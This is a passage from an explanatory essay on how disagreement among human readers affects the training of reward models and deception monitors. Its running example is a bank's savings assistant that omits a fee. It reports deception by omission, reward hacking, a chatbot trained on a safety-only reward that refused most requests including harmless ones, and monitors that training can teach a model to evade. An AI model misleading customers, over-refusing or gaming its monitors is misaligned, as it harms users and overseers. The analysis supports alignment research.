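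In the savings transcript, the choice of jury can produce any of the readers' answers. If two of three jurors judge like the reader who marked turn 3, the jury finds that deception begins there, but if two judge like the reader who marked nothing, it finds no deception. The stored data are the same in both cases, so the bank can change its jury without collecting new labels.

### Spreading each mark over its neighbours

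Music researchers often assume that annotators heard the same boundary and placed it slightly differently. Ullrich, Schlüter and Grill (2014), in *Boundary Detection in Music Structure Analysis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore trained a neural network to treat every moment near a mark as a boundary. If b is the marked time, each moment t within a distance E of b gets the label 1, with a weight in the loss that falls along a bell curve:

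weight(t) = exp(−(t − b)² / 2s²)

Here s sets the width of the curve. Moments further away get the label 0. Ullrich and colleagues call this "target smearing". It keeps the approximate position of each mark without treating it as exact.

The best amount of smearing depended on how the researchers scored the network. With a half-second tolerance, smearing of 1 to 1.5 seconds worked best, and with a 3-second tolerance, 4 to 6 seconds did. On the test songs, a network with 1.5 seconds of smearing had an F-measure of 0.46 at the half-second tolerance and 0.57 at the 3-second tolerance. A network with 6 seconds of smearing scored 0.29 and 0.62, but it also used longer excerpts at a lower resolution, so smearing doesn't explain the whole difference. The best earlier programs had scored 0.33 and 0.52.

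*Supervised Chorus Detection for Popular Music Using Convolutional Neural Network* (2021) instead lowers the target itself on either side of a marked boundary, producing a bump 2.5 seconds wide. The model therefore learns to predict a low probability at those moments, whereas a low weight would only reduce the penalty for an error there and leave "boundary" as the correct answer.

Neither method suits the savings transcript, where the readers objected to separate acts. Suppose each mark counts fully at its own turn and half as much one turn away, and the bank averages over the five readers. Turns 3 to 7 then get targets of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Turn 4, which no reader chose, gets a higher target than turn 3, where the assistant left out a fee.

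When annotators disagree about scale, a model needs a separate output for each scale. In *Music Boundary Detection Using Neural Networks on Combined Features and Two-Level Annotations*, Grill and Schlüter (2015) trained a network to detect the boundaries of both large and small sections of songs. One output for each scale worked better than a single output in which the small boundaries counted for less. They also found that training on two annotators' conflicting marks raised the F-measure by 1 to 2 per cent for networks given richer information about the music. A deception monitor could likewise have one output for the start of a misleading pitch and another for each misleading act.

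### Leaving the disputed region out

A developer can avoid choosing a target by giving disputed turns no weight:

loss = Σ w(t) × loss(t) / Σ w(t)

where w(t) is 0 for a disputed turn and 1 for any other. Lenin and colleagues did this with their contested replies. The method also discards what the readers agreed on in the disputed turns, such as that turn 5 is worse than turn 3.

The result depends on how "disputed" is defined. Leaving out the stretch between the earliest and latest marks removes turns 3 to 6 and labels turns 7 to 10 deceptive, even though one reader marked nothing. A rule that requires unanimity keeps only turns 1 and 2, both labelled harmless. If every transcript had one reader who saw no deception, the training set would contain no deceptive turns. A rule that requires 80 per cent agreement removes only turns 5 and 6. It labels turns 3 and 4 harmless because four of the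 five readers had not yet seen deception, which overrules the reader who objected to the omission.

The monitor will still give a probability for disputed turns like these when the bank uses it. Training did not set that probability, so it depends on which clear cases the turn happens to resemble. A value near 0.5 would be a coincidence, not a sign that the monitor had detected a dispute.

### A "controversial" label made by two models

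Adding a third label is a more visible way to mark difficult cases. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* adds the label "controversial". The Qwen3Guard team had too few labelled examples of controversial content, so it built the category with models rather than from annotators' disagreements.

The team split its training data into two halves. On the first half, it trained one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe examples. Both models then labelled the second half, and any item on which they conflicted became "controversial". The team repeated the process with the halves swapped, then used a larger model to clean up the labels. (The report is inconsistent about the effect of the balance. It first says that extra safe examples made a model more permissive, then that they produced the stricter of the two models.)

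Doubling the number of safe examples halves the odds that a well-calibrated model gives to "unsafe", while doubling the unsafe examples doubles those odds. Suppose a model trained on balanced data would give an item a 0.6 probability of being unsafe, or odds of 1.5. The models trained on the altered data would give it odds of 0.75 and 3, so the first would label it safe and the second unsafe. They would conflict on every item to which the balanced model gives a probability between one-third and two-thirds.

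The label therefore measures how sensitive a model's answer is to the balance of its training data. This may overlap with human dispute, since people often disagree about borderline cases. But an unfamiliar phrase could cause an item to be labeled controversial even if everyone would call it safe. People could also be deeply divided over an item that the models confidently classify as unsafe because the training labels consistently reflected one side.

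Qwen3Guard's users can treat items labeled "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen3Guard report compares a model trained with this third label to one trained without it on seven sets of user requests. The figures below are F-measures out of 100.

| Test set | Without the label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
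| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Average of all seven sets | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

Loose mode gains 10 points on OpenAI's test set, which has permissive rules, and strict mode gains nearly 5 on Aegis, which has strict rules. But the report gets its average of 89.4 by picking the better mode for each test set. Using either mode on every set scores slightly lower than having no third label.

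The label is still useful to an operator who knows which mode suits its policy, or who can find out from a small labelled sample. The scores show that a model with two thresholds can fit two policies better than a model with one, but not that it has learned where people disagree.

### What a single reward score averages

The same problem arises when annotators compare answers to train a reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the model's input, including who the annotator is and which standard they applied.

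Let P(a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer answer a to answer b. If every pair comes up equally often, Bradley-Terry training chooses the scores r that minimise the sum over all pairs of

−P(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(b, a) log σ(r(b) − r(a))

At the minimum, a small change to any one score makes no difference to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a, b)

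where both sums run over every other answer b. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for answer a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Since the left side rises with r(a), an answer with a higher average win rate gets a higher score. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it.

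The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose five annotators compare three answers to a customer's question. Answer A is a cheerful pitch that leaves out the fee, B is a pitch that states the fee, and C refuses to discuss the product. Three annotators rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, B beats A by 7 points to 6, even though three of the five annotators prefer A.

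| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer A to B. If the developer had left out the refusal, which nobody ranked first, A would have won. The three who prefer A could also make A win by falsely ranking B last, which would cut B's average to 40 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

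A single score also ignores how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly students from high-income families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The grants matter enormously to the low-income students, but each comparison counts as one vote, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the answers' average value to people from comparisons alone. The model's ranking would match that average if hidden differences affected all answers in the same random way.

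### Rewards with a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a version that gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that a beats b is then

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An even vote can now come from two answers that everyone rates about the same, with small spreads, or from one that divides people, with a large spread.

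To test whether this reveals hidden context, they used a dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion applied to each. They then calculated the share of the variation in scores that the answers explained. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness half alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure indicates that something unrecorded was influencing the choices, but doesn't identify it.

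Comparisons leave the size of the spread uncertain because doubling every mean and standard deviation changes none of the predicted choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points this out and fixes the scale by also asking whether each answer clears two quality thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "good". If the thresholds are set at 0 and 1, an answer judged acceptable 84 per cent of the time and good 50 per cent of the time has a mean and standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 60 and 40 per cent, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 2.

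The method improved results on four datasets with diverging preferences. In those experiments, the threshold labels came from scores by other reward models or judge models, so part of the estimated spread may reflect how hard it is to predict another model's score. The comparisons still drew on human votes.

A normal distribution also has only one peak. If half of the annotators rate an answer 0 and half rate it 4, the peak is at 2, a rating nobody chose. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adapting a technique from image generation. The model starts from random noise and turns it, step by step, into a set of ratings for an answer. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 sets of ratings, which can form several clusters.

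They compared the model's ratings with those of several people who had rated the same answers from 0 to 4. The human ratings for helpfulness differed by at least two points on 43 per cent of answers, and 24 per cent received both low and high ratings. The model's distribution of ratings overlapped with the human one by 55 per cent on average, compared with 49 per cent for a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall mix of ratings for every answer. For correctness, the baseline was closer to the human ratings than the model was on two of the three measures of distance, so the model captures only part of people's disagreement.

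The number of clusters is a weak sign of dispute. The model produced separate clusters of helpfulness ratings for 63 per cent of the answers that people rated both low and high, but also for 38 per cent of those whose human ratings differed by at most one point. Based on these figures, the chance that people's ratings differ by two points or more rises from 43 to about 53 per cent when the model produces separate clusters. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found the opposite error in other models, which often underestimated how opposed the ratings were. It also found that items with opposed ratings were harder to predict.

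## What should rewards and monitors do inside the disputed region?

A reward model can record how far people disagree about an act, but the developer still has to decide how much to penalise it. Suppose the bank trains its savings assistant by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more common if it receives more reward. Leaving out the fee at turn 3 helps sales and receives a reward of 0.3, while stating the fee receives 0. An act that every reader condemns receives a penalty of 1. Only one of the five readers condemns the omission, so the bank needs a rule for turning one objection into a penalty.

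### How training exploits a split verdict

Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour during this kind of training. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the standard result. The best policy assigns each answer y a probability proportional to

(original probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the answer's net reward and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Suppose the assistant originally left out the fee in 10 per cent of conversations, and β is 0.05.

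| Rule | Penalty for the omission | Net reward | Omissions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Average of the readers' penalties | 0.2 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Any one objection is enough | 1 | −0.7 | almost none |

Majority vote gives no penalty to an act that fewer than half the readers condemn. Under the averaged penalty, an act increases net reward whenever its gain is larger than the share of readers who condemn it. With β at 0.02, the averaged penalty would also produce omissions in 94 per cent of conversations. Showing each transcript to one randomly chosen reader gives the same penalty on average, so it doesn't help.

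If the unsupported claim at turn 5 and the false denial at turn 7 also earned 0.3 each, both would lose reward under all three rules. Training with either of the first two rules would therefore teach the assistant to stop lying and leave things out instead.

The third rule stops the omission, but it also penalizes honest simplification. Suppose the assistant rounds an interest rate of 3.96 per cent to "about 4 per cent" and one reader objects. The assistant loses a full point, so it learns to avoid plain explanations. The rule also becomes stricter as the panel grows. If each reader has an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting to a harmless sentence, at least one reader will object 23 per cent of the time on a panel of five and 64 per cent of the time on a panel of 20.

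The bank could keep averaging but raise the penalty for full condemnation above 1.5, so that a fifth of it outweighs the gain from the omission. The rounding would then get the same larger penalty, because one reader in five objects to it too. No rule that only counts objections can separate the two, but the bank could use the readers' reasons, since the omission leaves the customer with a fee she doesn't know about and the rounding costs her nothing.

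### Rewarding only "safe" answers

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, with a strict rule of this kind as the whole reward. The chatbot received a reward of 1 if the Qwen Team's guard model labelled both its reasoning and its answer "safe", and 0 otherwise, so "controversial" counted as a failure.

A second, hybrid reward used another model's score for helpfulness. It capped that score at −10 for unsafe responses and at −5 for refusals. The team tested the chatbots on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests. These are the results in the mode without written reasoning:

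| | Before training | Reward for "safe" only | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Safe according to WildGuard, another guard model | 64.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Safe according to a larger Qwen model | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |

With written reasoning, refusals rose from 6.5 to 95.2 per cent under the first reward and were 6.2 per cent under the hybrid. Refusing harmful requests is often right, but the first chatbot also refused many harmless ones. If its 96.6 per cent refusal rate covers all 2,210 requests, it refused about 2,135 of them, including at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones.

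The experiment shows that a reward for safety alone can produce a chatbot that refuses nearly everything, but not how much of this came from counting "controversial" as a failure. The hybrid reward added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't say whether that reward's "unsafe" category included controversial responses. All the training requests were harmful, so a refusal would have received the full safety-only reward even if "controversial" had counted as safe. A cleaner test would train two chatbots with the hybrid reward and vary only how "controversial" responses are counted.

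The two judges' scores are also what one would expect if training removes the clear failures first and leaves the disputed ones. After the hybrid training, the larger Qwen model still faulted 13.5 per cent of responses and WildGuard faulted 1.9 per cent, so WildGuard accepted at least 86 per cent of the responses that the Qwen model faulted. Before training, the same calculation gives a minimum of 33 per cent, though the true figure may have been higher.

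### Conservative concepts

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, proposed giving AI systems "conservative concepts", which leave out unusual and borderline cases. They imagine showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make screwdrivers. If its concept is too simple, it may make tiny ones because they are cheaper to make. If its concept is too narrow, only the original 10,000 may count as screwdrivers, so it couldn't make any more. They suggest one definition between these, which includes only objects that the system classifies as unambiguously screwdrivers.

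Arbital's *AI alignment* illustrates the same idea with burritos. The boundary of the concept "burrito" should be fairly simple but include as few things as possible, so that the next thing the system makes really is a burrito.

The bank has to choose which concept to narrow. A conservative concept of deception, covering only what every reader condemns, would leave the assistant free to omit the fee. The bank can guard against this by instead narrowing honest selling, the concept that earns the reward, to pitches that every reader accepts, which excludes pitches that omit the fee.

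Qwen3Guard's first reward scheme rewarded only clearly safe answers, and the chatbot fell back on refusing requests. A bank's savings assistant trained the same way might answer every question with "please read the brochure". The bank could avoid this by rewarding only pitches that are both clearly honest and clearly useful, though readers may disagree about usefulness too.

Taylor and colleagues presented conservative concepts as a research problem, ran no experiments, and said it was not yet clear what a reasonable conservative concept would be. They also pointed out that a classifier's training examples rarely include the strange cases that a system finds when it searches for the highest score. The savings assistant might find a pitch that the classifier rates as clearly honest only because no annotator has seen a trick like it.

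### Worst-case scores and penalties for uncertainty

A developer can also keep every score and combine them cautiously. Hahami and colleagues show that several common ways of doing this are versions of one formula:

cautious score = −τ log(average of e^(−r/τ))

The separate scores are r, and a smaller τ means more caution. The result approaches the ordinary average as τ grows and the lowest score as τ approaches 0. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula simplifies to μ − σ²/(2τ), which is the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

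Four readers in effect score the omission at 0.3 and the fifth scores it at −0.7. The mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.16.

| τ | Full formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 0.05 | −0.62 | −1.50 |

With τ at 0.5 or less, the omission is no longer advantageous. But at τ = 0.05, the variance penalty gives a score of −1.50, far below the harshest reader's −0.7. Hahami and colleagues warn about this and say no weighting of the actual scores could justify such a low score. They still recommend the variance penalty as a default, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate anything more detailed.

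A variance penalty can also lower an answer's score when one reader likes it more. If all five readers score an answer at 0.3, its cautious score is 0.3. If one of them raises that score to 1.3, the mean rises to 0.5 but the variance becomes 0.16, and with τ at 0.1 the cautious score falls to −0.3. With the full formula, raising one reader's score can never lower the cautious score.

Quantile rewards use a point near the bottom of the range of scores. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Dorka that learns the whole range for each answer and trains on its lower part. The omission scores −0.7 if the bank ignores the harshest 10 per cent of readers, and 0.3 if it ignores the harshest 25 per cent. The chosen percentage is the share of people who can object without reducing the assistant's reward, so training will favour profitable acts that slightly fewer people object to.

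Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, and recent experiments give these methods only limited support. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a small language model to predict how people in different countries answer opinion surveys. They combined the countries' scores into a reward by taking the minimum, the average or the maximum, or by using an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly. The worst-served country scored lower when training used the minimum than when it used the average, with 0.44 against 0.47 in one test and 0.37 against 0.38 in another. With the adaptive rule, which Srewa and colleagues recommend, it scored 0.45 in the first test and 0.34 in the second.

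These differences are small, and opinions about foreign policy are very different from judgments of harm. But the results show that training on the lowest score doesn't necessarily help the people who give it. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that a well-known worst-case method served a minority less well as the minority's share of the data shrank. This is probably because the method has to learn what the minority wants from fewer examples.

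Penalties for uncertainty have produced larger gains, but in settings less like the savings assistant's. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduced the weight of a reward when annotators disagreed about it or when several copies of the system estimated its value differently. This cut reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend, by up to 93.6 per cent. The tests used three simulated annotators, grid puzzles and simulated robots. Giving disputed rewards less weight may also not be enough for the bank, because if the omission's average reward only falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the assistant is still rewarded for it.

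*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) penalised answers on which several reward models disagreed. This lowered the paper's measure of risk from 0.29 to 0.05 for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The benefit shrank when the amount of disagreement varied less between answers. That makes sense, because subtracting the same penalty from every answer doesn't change their ranking.

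Reward models and people often disagree for different reasons. Reward models often disagree because they have seen too few similar examples, so their scores may be wrong and more data should bring them together. The five readers may go on disagreeing about the omission however many transcripts they see. Caution protects the bank from a mistake when reward models disagree, but when the readers disagree it gives extra weight to whoever objects most. The bank may have good reason to do that, but it can't derive that reason from the mathematics.

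### Training only on agreed cases

Leaving disputed examples out of training avoids having to decide how to reward them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues compared this with other ways of handling disagreement in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025). They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender, with about three people rating each answer on a five-point scale. They then used the ratings to make seven language models less toxic, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

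| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Training only on agreed answers worked far worse than the alternatives, but the amount of data may explain much of this. People disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the 1,761 answers, which would leave only about 260 with full agreement. A fair comparison would use training sets of equal size.

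Training set size is a less likely explanation for the gap between averaging and majority vote, because both give one label per answer. It could still matter if the researchers dropped answers on which no rating had a majority. The experiment measured toxicity by one model's standard, so it shows that disputed ratings contain useful information about toxicity in general, but not that the trained models handle disputed cases well.

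A softer version keeps every example but gives some less weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability and weights the training comparisons accordingly. It reports better results on two datasets, though one doesn't identify individual annotators, so the estimates there are rougher. If reliability depends on agreeing with others, a method like this can give a consistent dissenter the same low weight as a careless annotator. The reader who always objects to hidden fees would then have less influence than someone who follows the majority without thinking.

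### When should a monitor step in?

A monitor has to decide at each turn whether to intervene or let the conversation continue. Let p be the share of readers who think deception has begun. C_false is the cost of intervening when there is no deception, and C_miss is the cost of failing to intervene when there is. If p is treated as a probability, intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Intervening is at least as good as waiting when

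p × C_miss ≥ (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

In the savings transcript, p is 0.2 from turn 3, 0.6 from turn 5 and 0.8 from turn 7.

| Relative costs | Threshold for p | First intervention |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm | 0.10 | Turn 3 |
| Equal costs | 0.50 | Turn 5 |
| A false alarm costs three times as much as a miss | 0.75 | Turn 7 |
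| A false alarm costs five times as much as a miss | 0.83 | None |

The bank needs only a rough estimate of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The monitor intervenes at turn 3 whenever a miss is at least four times as bad. If the bank rates the two as equally bad, that ratio could be off by almost half in either direction and the monitor would still intervene at turn 5.

The harm from acting unnecessarily depends on what the monitor does. Showing the customer a list of fees does little harm if she has already seen it, so the bank might do that at turn 3. Handing the conversation to a human adviser does more, so that might wait until turn 5. Suspending the assistant for all customers would do great harm if it had done nothing wrong, so the bank might require the level of agreement reached at turn 7. A single conversation can trigger all three, so the bank doesn't have to settle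 on one onset.

C_miss should include only the harm that intervening can still prevent. Suppose the customer signs at turn 6, and intervening after that prevents so little harm that C_miss falls to a fifth of C_false. The threshold rises to 0.83, so the monitor does nothing at turn 7, even though four of the five readers (0.8) now see deception. A monitor that waits for more readers to agree can therefore miss its chance to prevent most of the harm.

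The rule also depends on the bank not training the assistant to avoid alarms. If the bank does, the omission goes unpenalized at any threshold above 0.2, just as it did under majority vote.

A third option is to refer the case to a person. If a referral carries a penalty of R and the person always gives the right answer, referral is the best choice when R is lower than both p × C_miss and (1 − p) × C_false. With C_miss and C_false both at 1 and R at 0.3, the monitor should refer the case whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.7. It would let the omission pass, refer the case at turn 5 and intervene without a referral at turn 7.

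Querying a person works best when the person can find out something that the monitor lacks. Taylor and colleagues retell a story about a classifier that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. Its pictures of Soviet tanks all showed sunny days and its pictures of American tanks all showed cloudy ones, so it had only learned to recognise the weather. They want such a system to detect that it has no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and query a person, who can then say which tank is which.

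At turn 5, a bank employee could check whether the bank has evidence that most customers are happy. But if the facts are clear and readers disagree about what counts as deception, the employee can only add a sixth opinion. A monitor that refers cases to a person only when its confidence is low may also fail to refer these cases, because it can predict with high confidence that readers would split 60 to 40.

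Taylor and colleagues did not test their proposal. Hahami and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which cases go to a stronger language model when a reward model is uncertain. That work doesn't show how well people would handle disputed cases, or how many they could handle before they started approving everything.

### A share of people is not a probability

A forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance of rain can check it against the weather, since it should rain on about one in five such days. The five readers judging the omission at turn 3 have no similar check. They may already know all the facts, and no later discovery will show that one omission in five was really deceptive. The cost rule treats p as a probability, so it needs some other justification here.

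Even for questions of fact, the share of readers is usually the wrong number. Suppose five readers check whether a contract contains an exit charge, and each independently makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time. Four say that it does and one says that it doesn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the charge exists are

(0.9 / 0.1)^(4 − 1) = 729 to 1

The probability is therefore 99.9 per cent, not 80 per cent. If a false alarm were five times as bad as a miss, a monitor that used 80 per cent would wait, even though the correct probability strongly favours intervening. Reading the contract would be better than relying on the probability alone.

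When readers' views really differ, one justification for the rule is that it adds up the losses to people. Each reader who sees deception adds C_miss to the total for waiting, and each of the others adds C_false to the total for intervening. The rule picks the option with the lower total. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends this kind of addition for reward models by arguing that it follows from widely accepted axioms.

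Adding up losses this way assumes that everyone on the same side has the same amount at stake. Suppose the reader who objects at turn 3 speaks for customers who would lose 10 units of money or trust without a warning, while each of the other four readers would lose 1 unit from an unnecessary warning. The losses total 10 without a warning and 4 with one, so the monitor should intervene even though p is only 0.2.

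If the readers resemble the bank's customers, the share of readers, p, also estimates the chance that a customer who later learned everything would feel deceived. The bank could check this by telling customers the full facts and asking whether they feel deceived. This makes p the probability of something that can happen, but it changes the question from whether the assistant deceived the customer to whether she would think it had.

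Five readers are too few to estimate reliably what share of the wider population would object. If one of the five objects, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from about 0.005 to 0.72, which includes both the 0.1 and the 0.5 thresholds.

As with Gordon and colleagues' juries, the estimate depends on who is on the panel. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the least consistent annotators in the PluriHarms ratings tended to rate requests as less harmful. Counting only the more consistent annotators, rather than all of them, changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and counting only the less consistent ones changed it for 11.

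Neither justification works if the customer has a right to the information. If the law requires a seller to disclose fees before a sale, the assistant has to state the fee at turn 3 even if all five readers would excuse leaving it out.

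## Who should decide where the line goes?

Only one of the five readers of the savings transcript counts the missing fee at turn 3 as deception. The bank needs to know what it wants the readers' answers for before it can tell whether that reader made a mistake, gave a useful warning or was outvoted.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgments train a model. In the extension role, annotators apply the developer's own views to cases the developer has no time to judge. In the evidence role, they help the developer learn facts about the world or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees. Each role calls for a different annotation project.

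| | Extension | Evidence about the world | Evidence about a community | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | People who judge as the developer would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | A random, representative sample of the public |
| What to ask | Which answer best fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
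| What disagreement means | Someone has misread the developer | Someone is wrong | The community is divided | People want different rules |
| How to combine answers | Usually one answer | Usually one answer | The share behind each answer | A fair procedure, such as majority vote |

### Extending the developer's judgment

OpenAI's researchers took the first approach in 2022 with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Coyne quotes them as saying they were "aligning to our preferences". They also tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

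If the bank uses its readers this way, its view of omissions determines who needs retraining, regardless of how the readers voted. If the bank doesn't regard omissions as deceptive, the reader who marked turn 3 has misapplied its view, however good the argument for the mark. If it does, the other four readers have misapplied it.

A written policy is the natural tool for deciding where the line goes. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) calls labelling under such a policy prescriptive, because detailed guidelines give a term one meaning and annotators set their own views aside. In descriptive labelling, the developer leaves the term open to learn how people understand it. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues ask developers to state whether they want to study disagreement or remove it as noise.

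A written line can be useful even if nobody thinks it is the only correct one. Many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, although people mature gradually, because a fixed date makes it clear which rules apply to whom. Suppose the bank's policy requires the assistant to list every charge whenever it describes a product's costs. Customers and regulators then know what to expect, and the bank can't quietly change its standard after a complaint. Annotators can also label turn 3 the same way in June as in January.

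A monitor that receives the policy in its prompt can apply a bank's rule to one conversation and a game company's rule to the next, without new training labels. In experiments, Casanova and colleagues found that models change their labels to follow the definition they are given. The developer remains responsible for the result because it wrote the rule.

### Do judges apply the same policy in the same way?

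These benefits depend on different judges reading the policy alike. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three judge models the full Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, and had them assess 5,000 responses from OpenAI models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5 per cent and o3 flagged 35.5 per cent. The judges' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

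Claude's greater strictness explains only part of its disagreement with o3. If Claude had flagged everything o3 flagged, plus others, the two would have disagreed on 12.6 per cent of responses, but they disagreed on 32.5 per cent. If agreement means that both flagged a response or neither did, o3 alone flagged about 10 per cent of all responses and Claude alone about 23 per cent, so making Claude more lenient would not reconcile them.

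One of their disagreements closely resembles the dispute over turn 3. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but prepared the children for college, and the model wrote one. The o3 judge found it compliant because it contained no falsehoods. Claude objected that deliberately leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. The parent had at least asked for the omission, whereas the savings customer didn't know there was a fee to ask about.

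The test scenarios forced a choice between two values, so judges probably agree more about ordinary requests. The judges are also old models, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations, so more careful reading might not remove them.

More recent work found similar gaps even for firm prohibitions. In *BMMS* (2026), three judges checked GPT-4o's responses to 40 test prompts for violations of hard constraints in its own specification, and found them in 35, 22.5 and 42.5 per cent of cases. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed between judges, so a bank could still use one judge to compare versions of its assistant. But it couldn't promise a regulator that violations were below 25 per cent without saying which judge had counted them. *SpecEval* (2025) also found that two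 judges slightly favoured their own outputs when applying their own company's specification.

Judges agree much more when the criteria are concrete. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), nine model judgments on each of nearly 40,000 checks of software designs reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. A single model judgment matched a human reviewer about 90 per cent of the time, as often as two reviewers matched each other. Two judges in *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) almost always agreed on whether a model had complied with a request (kappa 0.90), but gave the same harm score only 63 per cent of the time. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) found that judges agreed about safe answers to hostile prompts but disagreed about evasive ones.

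Judges would therefore probably agree about turn 3 under the rule to list every charge, but not under a rule against misleading customers about costs. The first rule produces agreement because its author has already decided that omissions count, but the bank still needs a reason for that decision.

Precise rules also need exceptions, which can get lost when developers turn a policy into separate tests. *BMMS* reports that one prohibition lost its exemption for cases where obeying it would enable a worse harm. The bank's rule might exempt customers who have already received the list of fees, and a monitor without this exemption would raise false alarms.

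A developer can look for such problems before using a policy. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that when five OpenAI models gave very different answers to a request, a majority of judges faulted all five answers 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent when the answers were similar. The bank could give a draft policy to several models and judges, then rewrite the clauses they disagree on.

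### Supplying evidence

If the readers' role is to give the bank evidence about something it doesn't know, counting their votes can help. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem shows that a majority is more reliable than one person if people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If five such readers are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time.

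The effect reverses when most people lack the relevant knowledge. Suppose five readers are asked whether customers who hear nothing about a fee will assume there isn't one, and each has only a 40 per cent chance of answering correctly. The majority will be right 32 per cent of the time. A single reader who has spent years advising people in debt may be a better guide than the other four together.

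In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that developers are wrong to value disagreement only on subjective questions. They expect it to be most useful when a task is complex or uncertain, or depends on knowledge from particular experience. In their example, an evaluator notices a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with an AI system's output. Whether the risk exists has a correct answer, but a majority vote gets it wrong because her colleagues don't know about those datasets.

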